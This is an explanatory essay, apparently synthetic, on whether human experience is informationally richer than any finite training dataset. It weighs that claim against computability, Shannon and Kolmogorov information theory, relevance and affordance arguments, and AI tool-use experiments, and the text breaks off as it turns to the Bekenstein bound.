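# Is human cognition informationally richer than any finite dataset? The argument, and the replies from computability and information theory

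## The argument and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text. Its developers pass a very large collection of writing through a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and tune those numbers until the network predicts the next piece of text well. Some critics of artificial intelligence hold that no system made this way can equal a human mind, however large the system is, because it learns from a finite dataset while people keep having new experiences.

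"Stream of experience" here covers everything that reaches a person through the senses and the body over a life, including the results of the person's own actions. A "finite dataset" is a fixed, finished collection of recorded symbols on which developers train a model. The argument has no canonical text. Different authors hold different parts of it, and put together the parts come to four premises and a conclusion:

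1. Human experience is an unbounded stream.
2. Human cognition depends on that stream.
3. A finite dataset holds only a bounded part of it.
4. A model can do no more than its dataset supports.

Therefore no model trained on a finite dataset matches human cognition.

### Who holds which premise

*Beyond Interpretable Benchmarks* (DiSanto, 2023) comes closest to stating premises 1 to 3 together. It likens human experience to "a continuous, dynamic dataset with an infinite range of potential values" and contrasts this with training data, which contains only the values that an annotator judged relevant. The contrast fits hand-labelled datasets better than it fits the training data of language models, which is mostly unannotated text.

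Birhane and McGann (2024) defend premise 3 more carefully in *Large Models of What?* They write from enactive cognitive science, which treats the mind as something a living body does in its surroundings. They reject what they call the assumption of data completeness, the belief that a dataset can contain all the essential characteristics of language use, because in their view speaking includes gesture, tone, hesitation and what a speaker leaves unsaid.

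Some AI research supports Premise 4. According to *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an agent (a program that acts as well as answers) trained on static records gains no competence beyond their distribution and doesn't learn what only trial and error would reveal. Achille and Soatto (2022) similarly argue that networks with recursion can represent many more abstract concepts than plain feed-forward networks can, but may still be unable to learn them from a finite dataset.

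Arguments like this come from phenomenologists (philosophers who study experience as people live it, such as Hubert Dreyfus), theoretical biologists, some cognitive scientists and some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun, who has compared what a small child sees with the text a language model is trained on. They do not all accept every premise, or even the conclusion. DiSanto says machines could in theory attain human-like general intelligence. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their claim of impossibility on the lack of adequate models of a system as complex as a person.

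Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, distinguishes several such claims. A sceptic may hold that human-level language is uncomputable, so that no computer could produce it given any amount of time. A weaker claim is that it is intractable, meaning computable but not with practical resources. A still weaker claim is that it is unlearnable, meaning that a program for it may exist but no feasible amount of data would let a model learn it. Guerzhoy also lists the claims that language models lack the capacity to represent the skill and that language is not a computation at all. Authors often move between these claims without separating them. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024), for instance, describes emotion and intuition as so far incomputable, then adds that even a computable mind would require exponentially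 growing data. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other. Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments are about learnability, which is the subject of premise 4 in the list above.

Premise 4 is also the most loosely worded. If "supports" means "contains", the premise is false of any model that correctly adds two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its data. If it means "allows the model to work out", the premise is close to a truism, and the argument depends on how much a model can work out from a finite dataset. Premise 2 has a similar gap, because a person's thinking may depend on a stream of experience without depending on every part of it. The conclusion follows only if human cognition needs the part missing from the dataset and the model cannot recover that part from the rest.

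### Three readings of "unbounded"

Premise 1 can be a claim about amount or precision. When someone looking at a coffee mug moves their head, the light on the glaze changes smoothly. If brightness and angle really can take every value in a range, an exact description of a single glance would need infinitely many digits, and any finite record would leave something out. DiSanto's "infinite range" fits this reading. The term for it is *infinite*, which means having no finite size, whether in length, precision or number of items.

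Premise 1 can also be a claim about time. The same person handles the mug every morning and each time experiences something slightly different, such as a hotter cup or a new chip in the rim. The total is finite on any given day, but no last day is fixed in advance, so it is *unbounded* in the strict sense. This is probably the least controversial reading of the premise. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* quotes a similar proposal for machines from Silver and Sutton, that agents should have their own stream of experience that continues, as a human's does, over a long time-scale.

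The claim can also be about kinds, such as the kinds of use an object has. People drink from a mug, but they also keep pencils in it, weigh down papers with it and leave it on a desk to show that the desk is taken. One person will put it to finitely many uses in a lifetime, but nobody could have listed them all beforehand. *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) infers from this a limit on all algorithms. *Indefinite* here means that no complete list of relevant features or uses can be written in advance, whether or not their number is finite.

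Something can be infinite in one way and finite in another. A metronome that ticks forever is unbounded in time, but one sentence describes everything it will ever do. A glance at the mug lasts a second and may still be infinitely precise.

Each reading of premise 1 requires something different of the other premises. If the stream is only unbounded in time, a person's experience up to today is finite, just as a dataset is, and a large enough dataset could in principle exceed it. Time therefore distinguishes people from models only if the person keeps learning and the model does not. If the stream is infinite in precision, premise 3 is secure, since no finite record is exact. But premise 2 then requires human thought to use differences too fine for any record, and people cannot even tell very similar shades apart. If the stream is indefinite in kind, the size of the dataset hardly matters,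 and the dispute is about whether a learner can cope with a use that no one listed. Defending premise 1 as a claim about time does not support a conclusion that needs infinite precision.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Calling one thing "informationally richer" than another compares quantities, so the comparison needs a unit. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Five such questions identify one letter from an alphabet of 32 equally likely letters, because $2^5 = 32$, so each letter carries five bits. The alphabet example comes from *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008), which compares the two main theories of how to measure information.

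The older of these is Claude Shannon's, from 1948. Its central quantity is *entropy*, the average number of bits needed to record the outcomes of a random source. Suppose that on a given morning the mug holds coffee with probability 1/2, tea with probability 1/4, water with probability 1/8, and nothing with probability 1/8. A diary could spend two bits a day on the four possibilities. A better diary gives the common outcome a short code: 0 for coffee, 10 for tea, 110 for water, 111 for an empty mug. Its average entry is then

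$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac18\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits},$$

and no code that keeps the entries readable can do better on average. In general, for outcomes $x$ with probabilities $p_x$, the entropy is $H(X)=\sum_x p_x\log_2(1/p_x)$.

Entropy depends on the probabilities of a source's possible messages, not on how complex any one message is. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages has an entropy of at most one bit, however complex the messages are. Stating the entropy of human experience therefore requires a probability distribution over possible experiences, which would be very hard to specify.

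*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the kitchen smells of coffee exactly when the mug has coffee in it. Before you check for the smell, the uncertainty about the mug's contents is 1.75 bits. Half the time there is a smell, and no uncertainty remains. The other half, the mug holds tea with probability 1/2, water with probability 1/4 or nothing with probability 1/4, which leaves 1.5 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 bits, so the smell provides $1.75-0.75=1$ bit of information about the mug's contents. In symbols, $I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X|Y)$, where $H(X|Y)$ is the average entropy of $X$ after $Y$ is known.

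This quantity is more directly relevant to the argument than entropy because it measures how much information a record preserves about a particular thing. The coffee's exact temperature may take endless digits to write down, but a thermometer with 32 marks can convey at most five bits about it, which is enough to decide whether to drink it. Grünwald and Vitányi quote a related remark by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, who wrote that real objects are "very (infinitely) complex", but that a map gives a good deal of information about a region even though the fine structure of its paper and ink is unrelated to that of the ground.

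### Programs, patterns and noise

Kolmogorov's own measure applies to a single object without using probabilities, and it relies on the idea of a computer program. The standard definition of what programs can do is the *Turing machine*, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a machine that swaps 0 and 1, moves right after each swap, and halts at a blank square will turn 0110 into 1001. The tape never runs out and there is no time limit. Grünwald and Vitányi suggest that newcomers picture a program in a general-purpose language such as C or Java, since a Turing machine can do whatever such a program can. Something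 is *computable* if some Turing machine can work it out.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then halts. For example, the string 01 repeated 500 times takes 1,000 bits to write out. The instruction "print 01 500 times" has 18 characters, or 144 bits at eight bits each, so the string's complexity is at most about 144 bits plus a fixed overhead for the programming language. Choosing another language changes only the overhead. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for arbitrary strings. Finding a short program proves that a string is simple, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

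A long string can contain far less information than data. A string of a billion zeros needs roughly 40 bits to specify its length, plus the overhead. A million tosses of a fair coin almost certainly need about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than there are strings. At most about one string in a million can be shortened by 20 bits or more. The string of zeros is therefore a thousand times longer than the record of coin tosses but contains far less information. A billion binary digits of π look as patternless as the coin tosses, but a short program generates them too, so how random a string looks doesn't show how much information it contains.

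More information does not necessarily mean more to learn. A string of coin tosses has the maximum Kolmogorov complexity for its length, but studying a million tosses does not help a learner predict the next one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal photograph with its pixels shuffled, which has high entropy but no structure that a model could learn and reuse. Grünwald and Vitányi state that entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and mutual information do not distinguish meaningful from meaningless information. A large bit count for human experience would therefore settle very little by itself, because much of the information could be as unstructured as the shuffled pixels.

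### How developers train a language model

Training starts by cutting text into *tokens*, which are usually a few characters long. The network reads a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and charges the network a penalty, $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave it. A probability of 1/8 costs three bits and a probability of 1/2 costs one. After each batch of text the program nudges the network's adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Over many repetitions this drives down the average,

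$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i},$$

which is also the average number of bits per token that someone using the model's probabilities would need to record the text. A model does well, then, by finding regularities that make the text cheaper to record.

When training ends, developers freeze the parameters. Deep Learning with Python's *Future of AI* treats this as a basic weakness and compares the finished model to a static database. The comparison is partly right, but a frozen model can still respond to new material that a user provides.

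Current training involves more than a single pass over an archive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 lists pretraining data from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. Post-training then shapes the model into an assistant. At that stage, developers commonly have the model attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts, so some of what it learns from did not exist when training began. The four premises best fit a model that learned from a finished archive and then stopped. If a model also learns from its own attempts, "its dataset" in premise 4 has to include the results of those attempts, which depend on what the model did.

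## Experience as a world with no fixed list of features

On the indefinite reading of premise 1, the problem is that nobody can list in advance which features of a situation will matter. Learning from its own attempts gives a model more experience, but does not solve this problem. Developers could extend a dataset forever and would still be choosing what to record without knowing what it was for.

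### Relevance comes before rules

Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this case in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The AI programs of the time worked with explicit facts and rules. Dreyfus argued that people understand facts against a background of skills, habits and purposes that they have never put into words. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age, the jockey and past results, but an allergy or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner could decide the race. A bettor who hears about the quarrel sees that it might matter. Such a program can't use the news unless its designers thought of quarrels, and if they add a rule about quarrels, they also need a rule for when it applies.

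Roli and colleagues credit Dreyfus with formulating the *frame problem*, which they describe as specifying what is relevant to a robot's goals in a given situation. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, extend the problem to every living thing, including bacteria. They borrow the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. In a *small world*, such as chess, every problem is well defined because the possible situations, the available actions and the goal are fixed at the start. In a *large world*, few problems are well defined, and the useful clues are scarce and ambiguous. They say that organisms live in a large world, while algorithms (procedures that a Turing machine could carry out) operate in small ones.

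What matters in a large world depends on the creature as well as on its surroundings. Jaeger and colleagues compare a paramecium with a porpoise. Both live in water, but to the paramecium water is like syrup that it has to drill through, while the porpoise hardly notices the viscosity and has to cope with the flow. They use the term *relevance realization* for the process by which an organism picks out what matters to it and so turns an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. They argue that the organism can apply rules only after it has done this.

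They use a regress to argue that no algorithm can do all of this. A program that has to choose which features to consider needs a set of candidates and a way of scoring them. Choosing the candidates is itself a problem of relevance, which needs its own candidates and scores, and so on. Rules of thumb don't help, because the program must first recognise what kind of situation it is in. Programmers could supply several ways of framing a problem and a rule for switching between them, but Jaeger and colleagues answer that this is only a larger predefined frame.

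The regress shows that explicit rules can't fully settle what is relevant, but a person who tried to settle it by explicit search would face the same problem. People avoid the regress because evolution and upbringing have shaped them so that some things stand out. A neural network seems to avoid it in much the same way. Nobody writes a rule for which words in a paragraph should count. Training adjusts the parameters until the words that help prediction have more effect on the output, and the network then computes its output without first searching for what is relevant.

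Dreyfus came to think the important question was whether training gives a network the same sense of relevance as a person. In the introduction to the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he accepted that neural networks work without explicit rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they shared much of the human body and its needs. His doubt concerns inductive bias, and so what can be learned, and doesn't imply that relevance is uncomputable.

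### The screwdriver and the engine block

Roli and colleagues do draw the stronger conclusion. They start from *affordances*, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. For example, a step allows climbing, and a locked door prevents entry.

A screwdriver is for turning screws, but people also use it to open paint cans, wedge doors and scrape putty off windows. An engine block can be a tractor chassis or a paperweight, its cylinder bores can hold wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues conclude that nobody can list an object's uses in advance. They call the number of uses indefinite, not infinite, because uses depend on the goals and abilities of whoever has the object, and those keep changing. Each new use can also suggest new goals.

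They then argue that nobody can deduce one use of an object from another. Holding down papers takes only weight, so you can't infer from an engine block being a good paperweight that it can also crack coconuts. The uses also have no natural order that a search could follow.

A programmer has to give a program an *ontology*, meaning the objects, properties and operations it works with. The program can combine these in new ways but, according to Roli and colleagues, can't add anything that wasn't there at least implicitly. They compare this to building with LEGO bricks, which fit together only in the ways their studs allow, however many bricks there are. If the builder also has sticky tape and a cutter, nobody can say in advance what will count as a piece or a join.

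Improvising a repair, such as stopping a leak with a cork, a waxed rag and duct tape, requires finding new properties in familiar things. They therefore conclude that algorithms "cannot jury-rig", that some behaviour of organisms is not Turing-computable, and that no algorithm will reach general intelligence.

A body doesn't help, in their view. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving about at random, the robot may discover that the block is hard, has sharp corners, and moves left when pushed. Until the coconut breaks, the robot can't tell which of these discoveries was progress, so success depends on luck over an unknown length of time.

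### Language with no complete inventory

Birhane and McGann make a similar argument about words. They reject the assumption of data completeness and also that of *language completeness*, the idea that a language is a finished, stable thing that someone could extract from the traces it leaves. They regard language as something people do together. Each remark is partial because it answers or anticipates someone else's, and settles one tension in a conversation while leaving or creating others.

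Their main illustration of the indefinite is "algospeak", the substitute vocabulary people use on heavily moderated platforms, such as "unalive" for "kill". Moderators who publish or enforce a list of banned words give people a reason to coin words that are not on it, so the list can never be finished.

Birhane and McGann also compare talking to a language model with playing a video game that generates its landscape as the player walks. The player never reaches the edge of the world, but the surfaces of objects blur up close because there is no more detail to see. They suggest that an endless supply of sentences can lack detail in the same way.

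They are right that no archive contains a whole language, but developers don't have to believe that one does. A child also hears only part of a language. Training depends on the much weaker assumption that regularities in the recorded part extend to the rest. A model that first encounters "unalive" in a user's message can often work out the meaning from the sentence around it, as a reader would. With frozen parameters, it won't retain the word afterwards unless the system stores it somewhere, so there is a real difference in continued learning. The evidence for the blurring is also thin, because the transcript they print is a single exchange with ChatGPT from April 2023, in which the program loses track of the conversation.

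### Testing the steps

Nobody can list all the uses of an engine block in advance, or deduce from its use as a paperweight that it can also open coconuts. But a program can work out both uses from the block's properties. Roli and colleagues themselves describe how a planning program would find the coconut use. The program needs three facts: the block has rigid, sharp corners; breakable things break when they hit such corners; and coconuts are breakable. The block's use as a coconut opener is not one of these facts. So the argument depends on whether somebody must supply the properties and rules beforehand.

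Nobody specifies a list of features in advance for a learner that works on raw images. Its inputs are brightness values at points in a picture, with no entry for "corner" or "coconut". If the trained network responds to corners, training produced the response. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) proposes that an agent could also learn what things can be used for by matching features, imagining possible movements, and correcting its guesses through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions. The paper agrees with the critics that networks trained on images with predefined action labels adapt badly to new surroundings. Its proposal is still a theory, and it assumes that the agent can build an internal model of its world, which is hard to do.

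Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection about deep learning. They reply that designers still fix the ontology implicitly, through the algorithm and the training set-up, because a program can find correlations only between variables that someone has defined. But those variables are pixels, and a fixed set of pixels need not limit a program to a fixed list of things it can recognise. The human eye also has a fixed set of receptors, which does not limit people to seeing things specified by evolution.

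That reply relies too heavily on the word "implicitly", which can be read in two ways. If an ontology implicitly contains everything a program could build from its inputs, then it already contained the coconut use and most of the other uses people might find, so the restriction excludes very little. If the ontology contains only what the designers had thought of, the restriction is severe, but programs routinely break it.

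With 26 letters and a space, there are $27^{200}$ possible strings of 200 characters, or about $10^{286}$. They include a description of every use for an engine block that anyone could state in 200 characters, even the uses nobody has thought of yet. A short program could in principle print all the strings, but it couldn't mark the good ones, and there are far too many to test one at a time, which is a serious problem of search and learning.

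Even if nobody can list the uses of an engine block in advance, it also doesn't follow that no program can find them. No finite list of prime numbers is complete, yet a short program can take any such list and find a prime that is missing from it. The program multiplies the listed primes together, adds one, and takes the smallest factor above 1. Primes have an exact definition and uses of an engine block do not, so this doesn't prove that a program can find every use, but it does show that the inference is invalid. Roli and colleagues come close to conceding this when they say that someone can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed, although this process never ends. Even if every fixed model misses some behaviour, there may be no single behaviour that every program misses.

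Roli and colleagues also discuss the objection that AI systems often surprise their makers. They answer that surprise proves nothing, since a chess program's move can astonish an opponent and still follow from the program's rules. This is correct, but a move that follows from rules may still be new and good. They also say that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, which is hard to reconcile with the open problems that AI systems have since solved.

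### Experiments with improvised tools

Several groups have tested whether AI systems can find unconventional uses for objects. *PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed 32 models more than 1,000 images of numbered objects, each with a task, and asked which objects would do the job. In the easy questions, the right tool was in the picture. In the hard ones it was missing, and the model had to improvise, for example by choosing a coin to tighten a flat-head screw. On the easy questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 93%, within the human range of 92% to 96%. On the hard ones, o3 had the highest model score, 49.5%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Humans scored 82% to 89% on the hard questions, a large gap, although only five people took part.

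Part of such a gap may come from perception, since a model that doesn't notice a coin can't use it as a screwdriver. *Beyond APIs* (2026) tested models on 2,510 queries about physical tools. When the task was to name every tool visible in a scene, the strongest model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly named tools, was 58.7%.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty by describing the objects in words. Each of its 14,000 tasks gives a model a household problem and a set of objects, with the attributes of every part listed. The model must pick the right object and the right part of it. Ten models averaged 51% for the object and 19% for object and part together. Qwen3-32B had the highest combined score, 26%, and GPT-5.2 scored 18%. Random guessing would do far worse, since a scene has 4 to 13 objects and an object has about seven parts on average.

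Models also did worse when the intended use was rare, as one would expect if they rely heavily on uses that people have often described. They were also poor at looking for relevant information. When GPT-5.2 had to ask for each object's description instead of receiving them all at once, its score on a sample of tasks fell from 14% to 8%. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had settled on an early guess and stopped looking, and had inspected the right object only 8% of the time.

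However, this benchmark is limited as a test of Roli and colleagues' argument. GPT-5.2 generated the catalogue of about 157,000 uses from which the tasks and their correct answers came. A test with an answer key can only cover uses that a person or model has already listed. Apart from whatever checks the designers run to rule out better alternatives, it has no way to credit a good idea that isn't in the key.

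Experiments with robots avoid this, because the physical result decides whether a tool works. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) start from almost the same premise as Roli and colleagues, that listing every feature of a tool that might matter is impractical. They therefore assume the robot doesn't know the relevant features at the start, though it knows how to do the task with one tool, such as pulling a puck closer with a toy hockey stick. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, suggests features that might determine whether the task succeeds. Software then alters the stick one feature at a time, for example by lengthening the shaft or changing the blade angle, and the robot tries each version in a physics simulator. Features that change the success rate count as causes, and the robot then looks for them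 in objects such as a selfie stick, a walking cane and a crowbar.

The scores below give the share of suitable tools that each method ranked at the top, over ten runs.

| Task | Simulated experiments on one known tool | GPT-5.2 choosing from an image | Simulation with exact models of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a distant object closer | 90% | 20% | 100% |
| Scoop sweets from a bowl | 40% | 0% | 50% |
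| Find a platform for reaching a high shelf | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

An older system that recognises familiar uses from images also scored 66.7% on the shelf task, where the candidates included a stepping stool, but it scored zero on scooping. The advantage of experimenting is clearest when the use is unusual. The experimenting system is similar to the coconut robot of Roli and colleagues, and it didn't depend on blind luck, because the vision-language model narrowed down what to try and the simulator showed what worked.

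The vision-language model missed about 4% of the relevant features, and at first it left out the tool's mass. Akbulut and colleagues often fixed such omissions by prompting it for more suggestions, but no later stage can recover a feature the model never proposes. This resembles the limit Roli and colleagues describe. The editing software also couldn't carry out 14% of the suggested changes, and the simulator got a toy shoe wrong because it didn't model how the shoe bends.

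*A²-VLA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar cycle of guessing and testing to teach a robot about unfamiliar tools. In one task the robot lifts a ring with a hook. In simulation, one candidate part of the hook never entered the ring, another let the ring slide off, and a third held it, so the program revised its account of what makes a hook work. Across three kinds of task, the method succeeded in 86.1% of simulated trials that adapted known movements to new tools. On real robots it raised the success rate by 30.7 percentage points over the control model it builds on. This is transfer more than invention, because the robot used the new tools for the familiar jobs of hooking, cutting and lifting.

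Other systems design tools from scratch. In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model propose tool shapes and movements, scored them in simulation, and had the model vary the best ones. Over 12 tasks, the results beat designs that people had described to the same model in words by a normalised average of 64.7%. They beat existing everyday tools by 24.3%, though only four such tools were in the comparison. In *RobotSmith* (2025), a system that designed its own tools succeeded in 50.0% of cases on average, against 11.1% for one that retrieved an existing tool. This comparison fits the argument unusually well, because retrieval is a search through a list and the program did better when it stopped relying on the list. The VLMgineer tools are assemblies of simple blocks in a standard file format, so in Roli and colleagues' view the system never left the LEGO world,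 but that world seems to contain many useful things that nobody had built.

Organisms are not perfect improvisers either. Roli and colleagues point to crows and chimpanzees that solve problems with improvised tools. But *Trapped by Expectations* (2025) reviews research on *functional fixedness*, the tendency to see only an object's usual function, and reports that both chimpanzees and people often fail to use a familiar tool in a new way. Humans outperform models from 2025 on PhysToolBench, but the difference is one of degree.

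### Goals and simulation

In all these experiments, people chose the task and decided what counted as success. Roli and colleagues would say that this is the central issue. In their view, an organism forms goals because it has to keep itself alive, which makes some things good or bad for it, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. They make the same point in their reply about deep learning, since designers supply the function that training maximises, and a learner with no goal or bias would have no basis for preferring one regularity to another.

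This is a better argument than the one about ontologies, but it supports a different conclusion. A system that can't choose its own goals may still find new means to the goals people give it, and to say that it "cannot jury-rig" is to say that it can't find new means. Roli and colleagues add that an AI program's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from its own history. This is wrong for a trained network on any ordinary meaning of "inputs", because the output also depends on the network's parameters, which are a product of everything it learned from.

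They take most seriously the objection that observation might never distinguish a real agent from a good enough imitation. They admit that their argument may then have no practical importance. They answer that their account of organisms explains more, because it covers self-maintenance and self-repair as well as goal-directed behaviour, though they acknowledge that these basic abilities have yet to be tested in the laboratory. It may well be the better theory of organisms, but that is no reason to expect a difference in what the imitation can do. They largely agree with a further objection, that new kinds of computing may remove the limit. Their claim covers only systems equivalent to Turing machines, and they suggest that machines built from living cells might escape the limit.

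Jaeger and colleagues argue that simulating a process does not make the process a computation. Church and Turing developed their theory to describe a person calculating by rote, and anyone who infers from a successful simulation that the brain is a computer has confused the model with the thing it models. They also reject the thesis that every physical process is computable as an unproven conjecture.

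The distinction is sound, but its importance depends on the process. A program that simulates a kidney doesn't filter blood, but a program that simulates a clerk doing long division does get the right answer. Thinking is more like the division if the question is whether a machine can produce the plans, sentences and repairs that people produce, but it may be more like the kidney if the question is whether the machine is alive or cares about anything.

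Jaeger and colleagues also make the stronger claim that no algorithm will ever fully capture relevance realization. To the extent that this is a claim about behaviour, it would help to have an example of something that organisms do and no program could, but opening a coconut with an engine block does not qualify, because a program could do that too.

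## Whether the stream of experience is infinite

The claim that experience is infinite in amount or precision is about quantity, so mathematics and physics can help to settle it. How many bits experience contains has little to do with whether anyone could have listed the uses of an engine block in advance.

Philosophers since Aristotle have distinguished two kinds of infinity. A process such as counting is *potentially infinite* if it can always go one step further, although it has taken only finitely many steps at any given time. A collection is *actually infinite* if it already contains endlessly many things, like the set of all whole numbers. A life that could always go on for another day would be potentially infinite, or unbounded. It would be actually infinite if a short stretch of it, such as one glance at a mug, could take any of endlessly many forms that the person could tell apart.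 Actual infinity would help the critics more, because no amount of recording could capture all of it.

### The case from continuity

Sound and the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane seem to vary as smoothly as the light on the coffee mug, so an exact record of them would also need infinitely many digits. Shannon (1949) wrote in *Communication in the Presence of Noise* that the source of a continuous signal has an infinite rate of information unless we know something more about it.

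If a brightness had a perfectly exact value, that value could encode every recording ever made. Shannon describes a method, due to the mathematician Georg Cantor, for packing two numbers into one by alternating their digits, so that 0.123… and 0.987… become 0.192837…. Repeating the method packs in as many numbers as desired. But the same reasoning applies to the temperature of a stone or the voltage in a laptop's microphone. If continuity makes experience infinitely rich, it does the same for nearly everything, including a computer's circuits, and excludes only datasets, which consist of separate symbols.

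A continuous sound seems to have infinitely many moments as well as infinitely precise values. But a signal with no frequencies above $W$ cycles per second can't change to a substantially new value in less than half a cycle of its fastest component, and Shannon proved that its values at points $1/(2W)$ seconds apart determine the whole signal exactly. People hear almost nothing above 20,000 cycles per second, so 40,000 numbers per second capture almost everything audible in a sound. (No signal can have both a strict upper limit on its frequencies and a definite beginning and end, but it can come very close.) Each of the 40,000 numbers could still need infinitely many digits.

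### Noise and the number of levels

Every real receiver is subject to noise, meaning random disturbances. Molecules jostle, particles of light arrive at irregular intervals, and the channels in a nerve cell's membrane open and close partly at random. The receiver cannot distinguish two brightnesses that differ by much less than the noise.

Suppose the signal has average power $S$ and the noise has average power $N$. The received values spread over a range proportional to $\sqrt{S+N}$, while the noise blurs each one over a range proportional to $\sqrt{N}$. The receiver can therefore distinguish about $\sqrt{(S+N)/N}$ levels. Taking the logarithm gives the *channel capacity*,

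$$C=\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)\text{ bits per sample.}$$

Counting levels like this is only a rough argument, but Shannon also proved the result. If the noise follows a bell curve and disturbs each sample independently, $C$ is the highest rate at which anyone can send information with as few errors as they like.

If the signal is 100 times as powerful as the noise, the receiver can distinguish about $\sqrt{101}\approx 10$ levels, and $C=\tfrac12\log_2 101\approx 3.3$ bits. This is about one decimal digit, which Shannon's earlier paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) equates with $3\tfrac13$ bits. So a single sample conveys only about one digit of the exact brightness, even if the brightness has an endless decimal expansion. At 40,000 samples per second, a sound with this much noise conveys at most about 133,000 bits per second. Making the signal a million times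 as powerful as the noise raises the capacity only to about 10 bits per sample.

Someone who looks for longer can judge brightness more precisely, because random errors partly cancel. Shannon points out that a receiver can distinguish two signals that differ only slightly if the difference lasts long enough. But precision improves slowly. At the same ratio of 100, a million samples of an unchanging brightness provide about 13.3 bits about it in total, or four decimal digits, and each further digit takes a hundred times as many samples. A person who stared at one lamp forever could learn its brightness to any precision but would know only finitely many digits at any moment, so the infinity is potential rather than actual.

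Shannon's formula gives an infinite capacity when the noise is zero. Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, explain that this infinity disappears in quantum theory. Energy comes in discrete packets, and a signal of limited power has only so many distinguishable arrangements of them. For one noiseless channel carrying power $P$, the maximum is $\sqrt{\pi P/3\hbar}\,\log_2 e$ bits per second, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. For one watt, this is about $1.4\times10^{17}$ bits per second.

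A critic might say that the noise is part of the experience, since the noisy value reaches the nerve cell and is as exact as the original. But further noise limits how precisely the next cell can respond to that value. The extra digits would also carry no information about the lamp, so they would add only randomness to the experience.

Shannon solved this by measuring a continuous source relative to a tolerance, so that the rate is finite once an acceptable error is specified. The acceptable error depends on who receives the message. The ear, for instance, is insensitive to some changes in the timing of a sound's component waves, so a recording can drop those details and sound the same. Because the source is continuous, every recording leaves something out, but it doesn't follow that a person could notice what is missing.

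### Turing's reply

Differences too small to notice might still affect what a brain does. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agreed that the nervous system is not a *discrete-state machine*, one that jumps between separate states as a digital computer does. A small error in the size of the impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. Some people inferred from this that no discrete-state machine could imitate the nervous system.

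Turing's answer relies on his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The two are physically different, he said, but the interrogator can't take advantage of this difference. He illustrated the point with a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict exactly what such a machine would type when someone asked it for the value of π. But the computer could choose at random among plausible answers:

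| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. The entropy of these answers is only about 1.8 bits, even though the analyser's parts move smoothly.

The argument from sensitivity has a good reply. If a disturbance smaller than the noise can change what someone says, then their words depend partly on chance, and they might have said something else in the same situation. A machine that gets the probabilities right is as close to that person as a second run of the same person would be, so an imitation doesn't have to predict every word one brain produces.

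However, Turing's reply assumes that somebody knows the right probabilities, which are easy to estimate for an analyser computing π but much harder for a conversation. He showed that continuity does not prevent imitation, but left open whether a finite dataset contains enough to learn from. His reply also concerns only what an interrogator can observe, so a critic who cares about the inner experience of a continuous brain can accept all of it.

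### The Bekenstein bound

Arguments from noise depend on the receiver, and a critic may suspect that the brain can store finer differences than these arguments allow. In the early 1980s the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on information that would apply to any object, whatever its design.

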